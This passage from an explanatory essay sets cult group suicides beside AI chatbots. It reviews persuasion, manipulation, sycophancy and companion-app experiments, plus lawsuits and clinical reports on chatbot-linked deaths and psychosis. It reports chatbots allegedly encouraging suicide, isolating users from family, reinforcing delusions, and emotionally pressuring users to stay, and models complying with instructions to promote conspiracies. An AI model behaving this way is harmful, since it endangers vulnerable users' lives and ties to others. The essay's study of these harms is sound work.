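| Bounded choice | Yes, because members influence one another | A trusted leader, whatever the motives | No |
| Conflict with outsiders | Yes | Usually, to say who the enemy is | Yes, real or imagined |
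| Religious meaning | Helpful, but one believer can hold it alone | Not once the teaching exists | No |
| Crisis of charisma | Yes, because the leader needs followers | Yes | No, though one often adds pressure |
| Altruistic suicide | Yes, or at least someone to die for | No | No |

Religious meaning is probably the easiest part for a chatbot to supply, because a person can take it from words alone. The two Heaven's Gate believers who killed themselves after March 1997, for example, had no leader left to obey. A chatbot could also supply an imagined enemy if it agreed with a frightened user who thought people were watching the house. It could supply part of bounded choice, since personal closure is a state of one person's mind, but it has no group of fellow members to set an example.

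The crisis of charisma applies least to chatbots. A chatbot has no failing heart and no donors asking for their money back. Its constant availability may also deprive it of one source of charisma, the leader's absence. Lalich writes that Nettles and Applewhite kept away from their early followers, who never knew whether they would see the pair again, and that this made those who stayed more dependent on them.

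Conflict and a leader's crisis best explain the timing of the deaths, but these explanations also rely most on an enemy or a leader. If a chatbot contributed to a death, the timing would more probably depend on events in the user's own life, such as an illness or the end of a relationship. In Durkheim's terms, the suicide of a lonely person who talks mainly to a chatbot would be closer to egoistic suicide, which stems from having too few ties to other people, than to the altruistic suicide of the Heaven's Gate students, who had given themselves almost entirely to one group.

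## Controlled experiments on commitment and on AI persuasion

Researchers cannot rerun Jonestown without the rehearsals, or Heaven's Gate without its rules, to measure how much each mattered. Experiments can isolate a single influence, but most have tested influence over things like yard signs, petitions and opinions.

### Small requests before large ones

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, tested whether people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a bigger one. They phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about household soap. A few days later they asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request.

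In another experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to allow a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front yard. Without an earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had already accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Signing a petition for an unrelated cause raised the figure to nearly half. A different person made the large request, so loyalty to the first caller can't explain the result. The researchers suggested that people who say yes once may start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

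Later results are much weaker. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, a repeat of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine, notes that pooled studies usually show a small effect and that nobody has matched the size of the original effect. In 2003 the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. The effect seems real but modest, and it depends on where and when people try it. Putting a small sign in a window is also easy to undo, unlike the steps that Peoples Temple members took.

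### Standing by a bad decision

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to manage an imaginary company's research money. Some students chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that an earlier manager had chosen. Staw then told each student that the chosen division had done either well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to split between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million on average.

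Staw thought the students were trying to justify their first decision. But they might also have picked that division because they saw something good in it, and still believed in it after a bad year. So even this experiment doesn't fully separate past investment from sincere belief. Later experiments have often, but not always, found the effect. Staw's 1977 follow-up with Frederick Fox suggested that it weakens as bad news continues.

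### One ally

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines matched a fourth. Everyone else in the room was secretly working for him, and on most rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students went along with the group in about 37% of their answers, although roughly a quarter of them never did. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of that level. If that person later joined the majority, the errors came back.

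This experiment has held up better than the other two. A 1996 review of 133 studies from 17 countries by Rod Bond and Peter Smith found that conformity had declined in the United States but not disappeared. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment in Switzerland in 2023 with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers.

Asch's result suggests that Christine Miller's lack of an ally at the last Jonestown meeting mattered a great deal. Asch also found that a single person who contradicted a student had very little effect, so a chatbot probably wouldn't have the power of a unanimous group. But it could act as an ally. Asch's ally helped people resist a majority that was wrong, and the same support from a chatbot could presumably make it much easier for someone to hold on to a false belief that all their friends and family reject.

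### The challenge to "When Prophecy Fails"

For almost seventy years, people have cited *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) as proof that a failed prophecy makes believers more devoted. In it, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, who predicted a great flood for December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, her followers became more convinced and started looking for converts. Festinger explained this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own actions. People can relieve it by changing whichever belief is easiest to change.

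Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, reports almost the opposite. Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its members stopped trying to win converts. Kelly had access to Festinger's papers, which the University of Michigan kept sealed until early 2025, according to the history website Bunk. He accuses the researchers of faking psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the events at the climax of the study. So even where the group behaved as the book says, the researchers may have caused it.

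Kelly adds, in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia, that scholars who watched other groups through failed prophecies generally did not see what Festinger had described. *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a news report that says not everyone thinks this overturns the theory of dissonance. That seems fair, because the theory also rests on laboratory work, but some of that work is in doubt too. In 2024, 39 laboratories asked 4,898 people to write essays, some of them arguing against the writer's own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than people who feel obliged to write, but they didn't. Writing against one's own opinion did shift people's attitudes compared with writing a neutral essay.

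This result gives some support to the idea that Jonestown's written pledges could influence the people who wrote them, and less to the idea that telling followers they were free deepened their commitment. Heaven's Gate survived several failed prophecies, and the evidence for that doesn't depend on Festinger. But when Chen Tao's prophecy failed, the episode ended peacefully, so a failed prediction won't necessarily make a group more dangerous.

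### How far AI can move an opinion

Recent AI experiments are far larger than these classics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with competitive debaters and people who persuade for a living, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The team included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. The debaters, four of whom had been world champions, chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

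| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion contest | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

These shifts are relative to a chat on a neutral topic. The models' advantage seems to have come mainly from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense of whether a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to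 the share of that partner's claims that were false.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring about a single 14-minute chat, but the trial can't show what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every evening, before the effect of the last conversation has faded. The participants were also talking to strangers, whereas a companion app's users may feel that they are talking to a friend.

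An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes some models more persuasive than others by testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Extra training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained.

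Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which counts against the fear that a chatbot persuades mainly by knowing its user. However, the models had only details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion. They did not have what someone might confide over months about a marriage or an illness, which might matter more.

### From opinions to actions

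*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The researchers used petitions because people can change a survey answer without acting on it. After conversations averaging seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a comparison group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another.

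The conditions that changed the most opinions did not produce the most signatures. Facts were good at changing minds, but a strategy built on them was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. Another strategy used escalating commitment, as in the yard-sign experiment, and raised signing by 20.6 points, while a mixture of everything raised it by 23.7. So a model can use escalating commitment, but it worked only slightly better than most of the alternatives.

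The model increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause. If persuasion to suicide worked the same way, which no trial has shown, people already thinking about it would be in the most danger. Conrad Roy, who had attempted suicide before, fits that pattern.

Models can also persuade people to donate money. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with a model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a chat with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither chat had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

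### Manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation, which they define as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The model discussed public policy, investments or food supplements while pursuing a hidden goal. The team also told it to use manipulative tactics with some participants. A comparison group read cards instead of chatting with the model.

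In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it was given only the goal. But the extra manipulation usually made no significant difference to what people believed or did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while speaking ill of other people and casting doubt on someone's surroundings were correlated with more. Those last two tactics resemble what Jones and Di Mambro told their followers about outsiders. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis, and the tactics may not have caused the change.

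The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, and results in India differed considerably from those in the other two countries. A company therefore can't test its model on one subject in one country and assume the result holds elsewhere. The team did not test companionship, romance or mental health, the settings closest to the cases in the lawsuits.

### Raising and lowering false beliefs

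The same models can talk people into a conspiracy theory or out of one. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. GPT-4o with most of its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version had about the same effects. People rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for the conspiracy, perhaps because it wasn't challenging them.

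One participant was initially 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After a conversation full of invented evidence, the participant was 99% sure. A second conversation corrected the false claims, and the figure fell to 10%. This case was extreme, but participants generally believed the conspiracy less after the corrections than they had at the start.

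Telling the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained almost as effective at debunking them. A model can still mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. When newer models were told to raise belief in a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points, so the developer's choices evidently matter a lot.

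The findings also support the more hopeful view that a chatbot could in principle be the outside voice that people at Jonestown lacked. Changes of 40 points or more were more common when the model debunked a conspiracy theory (16% of people) than when it promoted one (7%). But the participants began unsure, and a committed believer might close the chat. The participants also heard the correction straight away, whereas outside an experiment nobody would be waiting to correct a false belief that had built up over months.

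### Prolonged use and attachment

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how repeated conversations with an AI affect people over several weeks. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warmest versions claimed to have feelings and experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

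People liked the warm versions at first but found them less engaging as the month went on, even as they grew sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. The warm versions produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 users, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional subjects. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models and weaker with the warmest, so the most affectionate chatbots aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

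Warm models lifted people's mood briefly, but after a month they had neither measurably helped nor measurably harmed emotional health, loneliness or social life. Similarly, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who chatted with a companion for three weeks were no more or less lonely than people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that, at a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. The trial had only 183 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect, but it suggests that most people can use a companion app for a few weeks without becoming hooked.

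Heavy chatbot users seem to be worse off. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, and people who became lonelier during the study may have chatted more as a result. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year, and links sustained companionship to lower well-being through less contact with people. That study did not randomise usage either, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

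### What flattery does

Experiments on sycophancy have found clearer effects, which are directly relevant to isolation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that could disagree with them. On a seven-point scale, those who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more certain that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. This may be partly because it mentioned the other person less often. They still trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

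In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those who discussed their problems with a sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people than users of a neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others. They were less satisfied because the people in their lives no longer seemed much better than the chatbot at making them feel understood.

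This is far milder than the distrust of outsiders in Heaven's Gate, and no chatbot told the participants to avoid anyone. But after trying a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 54.6% of people chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so some users would probably seek out this influence even if developers made it optional.

### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps using a program that chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The replies suggested that the user was leaving too early, hinted at something interesting still to come, or implied that the chatbot would suffer. The sixth, a wellness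 app designed by a public benefit corporation, never did this.

In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, people who got a plain goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average. Those who got a hint of something still to come stayed for 98 seconds and sent about 14 times as many messages. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, but guilt and enjoyment did not. Many people answered politely, as they would to a person. Of those whose further messages the researchers examined, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

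Ninety-eight seconds is not comparable to being held by the guards at Jonestown. The finding matters more for someone trying to end a long, harmful conversation at three in the morning. It also shows that a company can build in pressure to stay without anyone intending to harm a particular user.

### Relief from distress

There is some evidence that talking to a chatbot can also reduce distress. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale among users and by less than three among people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, and the researchers monitored the conversations, which makers of ordinary companion apps generally don't do.

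In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, another companion app, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so nobody can check what those students would have done without the app. But a death that a chatbot helped to prevent would never appear in a lawsuit, so the benefits are harder to see than the harms.

### Why no trial can test the real thing

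A 13-point shift on a policy question is very different from a decision to die. The shift is an average, most of it fades, and the person loses nothing by changing their mind again. Someone considering suicide usually has strong reasons to live, including fear, habit and other people, and a persuader would have to overcome all of them at the moment of acting. Even Roy, after weeks of pressure, stopped partway through his attempt. The petition and donation trials tested nothing like this, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts they measured as relatively low-cost.

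Researchers can't close this gap by raising the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues state that inducing real harm in an experiment is not defensible, and they used small sums of money and invented products instead. Costello and colleagues did not let participants publish a post in favour of a conspiracy, and corrected the false claims afterwards. Even a milder experiment that moved people slightly towards suicide would put some of them in danger, and its organisers could not be sure of undoing the effect.

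These trials are also far too small to detect rare harms. If a companion app contributed to the suicide of one in every 10,000 users over a month, that would mean a thousand deaths among ten million users. In a trial with 2,000 users, there would be about an 82% chance of no such death, and if one did occur, nobody could tell from a single case whether the app was to blame.

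## Lawsuits and clinical reports about chatbots and death

Trials of a few thousand people can't detect a harm as rare as suicide, so most of what we know about chatbots and death comes from individual cases. In a typical case, a family found long chat records after a death and sued. The complaints quote those records, but the lawyers chose the quotations to help win the case.

### Jonathan Gavalas

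In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his son Jonathan. His complaint contains the closest known parallel to the language of the groups. Jonathan, 36, lived in Florida, worked with his father in the family's debt-relief business and was going through a divorce. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, says Jonathan turned to Google's chatbot, Gemini, for comfort and to talk about video games (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

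Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) describes what the family alleges happened. In August 2025, Jonathan was using Gemini for ordinary tasks such as help with his writing. After he started using the voice version, Gemini began to talk as if it could influence real events, for example by deflecting asteroids, and called him its husband.

The family says he never asked for this persona. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws on the lawsuit and on transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal, says he named the chatbot "Xia". But AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* summarizes the complaint as saying that the chatbot started calling itself Xia. The difference matters because a chatbot that continues a user's game is easier to defend than one that starts a romance unasked. He came to believe that Gemini was conscious and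 trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

On 29 September he went armed to a storage area near the airport to intercept a truck that was supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini had allegedly told him to leave no witnesses. No truck came, and over the next few days he tried to carry out other assignments. Gemini allegedly told him that each was part of a larger campaign, so one failure did not count against the whole story.

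The complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced him that he was under federal investigation and that his father was a "foreign intelligence asset", according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*. His father was also his colleague, so he was one of the people most likely to notice a change in his son. If the son believed this claim, he would have been unlikely to ask his father whether the mission made sense.

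By 1 October Gemini was allegedly describing his death as "digital transference" and had started a countdown. It told him that his "vessel" had served its purpose. CBS News quotes an exchange from the complaint in which he wrote that he was afraid of dying and Gemini replied that he was choosing to "arrive". Gemini also drafted a suicide note about joining his "AI wife" in a "pocket universe". He died on 2 October.

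"Vessel" is very close to the "vehicle" of Heaven's Gate, and "transference" to the Solar Temple's "transit". The complaint also describes a destination, a reunion, a deadline and a denial that he would really die. Applewhite took about twenty years to put these ideas together, but they allegedly appeared in Gemini's messages within two months, most of them in the last few days. A language model could produce them without a plan, because the text it learns from includes science fiction about uploaded minds and probably a good deal about Heaven's Gate.

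The family says Jonathan several times expressed doubts about ending his life and worried about what his death would do to them. Gemini allegedly told him to leave letters and videos to say goodbye. If so, it turned his concern for his family from a reason to live into another task to finish.

Google replies that Gemini made clear to Jonathan that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It says Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, but that AI models are not perfect. O'Brien also reports that Gemini tried to refer Jonathan to a helpline. The referrals don't contradict the family's account, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the story in the next. Jonathan thought the chatbot was a prisoner, so he might even have read a statement that it was only software as something its captors made it write.

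The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times for sensitive content and that nobody intervened. Edelson says it isn't clear whether any human reviewer saw the most alarming conversations.

Jonathan had no documented history of mental health problems, according to The Decoder. That makes the chatbot a more plausible cause, but people can have a first episode of psychosis or mania in their thirties, and the stress of a divorce might have contributed to one. An illness that began for other reasons could also have made him use Gemini more.

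### Renaming death in other cases

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported an earlier death. A health researcher in his thirties, with two young children, had talked for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He was already extremely anxious about climate change. According to his widow, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity, and it wrote that they would live together in paradise. He seems to have had a cause to die for, as at Jonestown, and a reunion to look forward to, as in Heaven's Gate. His widow believed he would still be alive without the chatbot.

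Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in Florida in February 2024, after months of talking with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a Senate committee that she was the first person in the United States to sue an AI company for wrongful death over a suicide. In the last exchange, Sewell wrote about coming home to the character, and the chatbot urged him to come.

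The chatbot may have been continuing a romance in which one character asks another to come back, since in an earlier chat it had told Sewell not to hurt himself. Anyone who knows what happened next will read "home" as a word for death, and Sewell may have read it that way too, just as Solar Temple members could fill in the meaning of "transit". If so, the chatbot could have encouraged him without any sentence in its reply that a filter for suicidal language would catch.

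According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), 23-year-old Zane Shamblin indicated to ChatGPT early one morning in 2025 that it was time to end his life, and it replied that he had not vanished but had "arrived". Gemini, which is made by a different company, allegedly used the same verb with Jonathan Gavalas. The overlap may just reflect the ordinary language of hymns and obituaries, but ChatGPT was writing to a living person who was about to die.

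The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is suing OpenAI. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the firms representing them, alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" (the ancient Greek idea of a life well lived) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He said Mathias came to believe that someone with a character as good as his was bound to suffer.

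The firm says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that the police found no family or emotional cause. But many teenagers read bleak philosophy without coming to harm, and a word count cannot show who raised the subject or how ChatGPT replied. Its replies would matter a great deal because ChatGPT, unlike a book, can respond to a boy who applies a bleak argument to himself.

### Secrecy and repeated discussion

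Other complaints are less about what death means and more about the people around the user. Adam Raine was 16 when he died in California in April 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT dissuaded him from telling them about his suicidal thoughts. When he mentioned his brother, ChatGPT allegedly replied that his brother had met only part of him, while it had seen everything. This is milder than calling a father a foreign agent, but it could still make a boy less likely to talk to his family.

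Adam's parents also count 213 mentions of suicide in his messages and 1,275 in ChatGPT's. These counts suggest that the subject came up very often, but ChatGPT's total isn't a count of harmful replies, since some of its mentions must have been attempts to direct him to help. Repeatedly discussing a death beforehand is a form of rehearsal, and it might have made the idea more familiar to him even when the replies were cautious.

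In another suit, Kristie Carrier's lawyers allege that ChatGPT discouraged a young woman from seeking outside help and deepened her isolation before she died, the Daily Journal reports. A November 2026 suit against Google concerns a 13-year-old called Emma. Her lawyers at the EdTech Law Center allege in *Emma v. Google* (2026) that Gemini diagnosed her with several severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress from her family. They say she came across Gemini in her search results on a school laptop, without looking for a chatbot. By March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it.

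Leaders of the groups benefited when members hid their doubts from relatives. A chatbot doesn't benefit from secrecy, but it may still learn to keep users' secrets because users like replies that respect their wishes. A frightened teenager's request for help hiding something is an ordinary one, and an agreeable chatbot may well help. Sycophancy could therefore cause some of the isolation that leaders created on purpose.

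Many of the cases against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which the company has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. Seven suits filed in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI released it too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). Four of the people in those suits had died by suicide. The allegations may therefore be weak evidence about the models of late 2026, although Emma's lawyers are complaining about a Gemini model that Google released in December 2025.

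### What the courts have decided

| Case | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| Garcia and other families against Character.AI and Google | Settled in January 2026 |
| Raine, Shamblin, Habib and others against OpenAI | Among 33 suits that a San Francisco court is handling together |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams against OpenAI and Microsoft | Part of the same San Francisco proceeding |
| Estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg against OpenAI and Microsoft | A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause the case |
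| Gavalas against Google | Google filed its reply in support of dismissal in July 2026 |

Garcia's case produced the first important ruling. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead, including wrongful death, but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The companies had argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred the suit, but Conway said they had not shown this at that early stage, as Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025) reports. The case was due for trial in November 2026, but Garcia settled, so no jury considered whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death. Her settlement and those with other families contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026).

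In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex calls them all wrongful-death suits, but only five of the eight that the lawyers described in their motion concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the number of coordinated suits had reached 33 by 1 December. In October eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Their suits resemble earlier claims against Meta over social media.

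In its November 2025 answer to the Raine suit, OpenAI blamed Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. These points are relevant to what caused his death, but they don't settle the case. A long history of suicidal thoughts makes a person more likely to die regardless of what a chatbot does, but it also makes them more susceptible to a chatbot's influence. The significance of the referrals depends largely on what ChatGPT wrote in the messages between them.

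In its May 2026 motion in the Gavalas case, Google argued more broadly that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product-liability claims (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). In its July reply, the company added that nobody can sue over a "hazard" that lies in words and ideas, and that the First Amendment protects people's use of expressive tools such as Gemini (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026). OpenAI has similarly argued, in cases about a shooting at Florida State University, that ChatGPT isn't a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

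Earlier case law gives Google some support. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected, partly on free-speech grounds, a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. But Osbourne was singing to the public and couldn't hear a listener say he was frightened. A chatbot's replies depend on what the person has just written, which makes them more like Michelle Carter's phone call. The court that upheld her conviction, however, was judging a human who understood what Conrad Roy was doing. The families mostly avoid the question of what a chatbot understands by blaming the companies' design choices.

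### Clinical reports

Psychiatrists can examine a living patient, which is not possible in most of the lawsuits. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had never had psychosis or mania before. After a long stretch without sleep, she asked the chatbot whether her brother, a software engineer, had left behind a digital version of himself. It first answered that it could not replace him, but as she went on, it mentioned tools for "digital resurrection" and assured her that she was not crazy.

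She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication. About three months later, after she had stopped taking it, the delusions returned during another period of poor sleep and heavy chatbot use. Because her medication, sleep and chatbot use had all changed, the relapse doesn't show whether the chatbot caused it. She also had depression and anxiety, took a prescribed stimulant for attention problems, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. The doctors could see that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusion, but they couldn't tell whether she would have become psychotic without it.

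Tech Justice Law makes a similar allegation in one of the October 2026 suits against OpenAI. Mariah Hill longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and the firm says months of conversation with ChatGPT left her psychotic. She is now recovering. Neither woman died. Wanting to hear from the dead is an ordinary part of grief, but a chatbot that plays along could make a reunion feel possible, which could be dangerous for a suicidal user.

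Larger collections of cases show that many patients had other risk factors. Keith Sakata, another San Francisco psychiatrist, said in 2025 that he had treated a dozen people in hospital that year whose psychosis involved chatbots. He said that some had recently lost a job, used drugs or alcohol, or already had a mood disorder, and that AI was rarely the only factor. Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed more than a dozen cases from press reports, in which recurring themes included a spiritual awakening, a belief that the chatbot was conscious or godlike, and romantic attachment. Jonathan Gavalas's alleged beliefs fit the last two. However, journalists tend to report the most striking cases, which may be why the same themes recur.

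Danish researchers Sidse Olsen, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and a colleague searched a less selective source, the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, for notes that mentioned chatbots. They found 38 patients, about 0.07%, whose chatbot use might have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. They also found patients who had used chatbots in helpful ways, such as for company. The true share of patients harmed is probably higher, because staff rarely ask about chatbots, but the figure can't be applied to the general population, since everyone in the records was already a patient.

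In many of these cases, the user and the chatbot may influence each other. People in a manic episode sleep little, talk a great deal and have grand ideas, so a chatbot that is available all night suits them well. Its agreement may then make the episode worse. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, July 2026) describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he tried to kill himself. His claim may be true even if the mania began before ChatGPT encouraged it.

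### What a chat log can prove

A complete chat log shows what each side wrote and in what order, so it can settle some important disputes, such as who introduced a romance, whether a hotline number appeared before or after a reply that encouraged suicide, and how the chatbot responded to doubts. This is better evidence than exists for most of the groups, where researchers rely on broken tapes and survivors' memories. But a log may be missing deleted chats, and it can't show an argument at home, a missed dose of medication or what the person really believed.

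It is much harder to know whether the person would have died anyway, as it was with Conrad Roy. The best evidence would be an exchange in which someone hesitates and the chatbot urges them on, and the Gavalas complaint alleges several. Even these wouldn't show that Gavalas would have lived for years without Gemini.

The lawsuits also don't show how often such deaths happen. The American suicide rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year, so among ten million users typical of the population, about 1,400 would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would leave chat records about their despair, and some would look terrible. On the other hand, some cases never reach court because the family never unlocks the person's phone and so never sees the chats. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use chatbots, or study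 much larger samples of conversations.

### Deaths of more than one person

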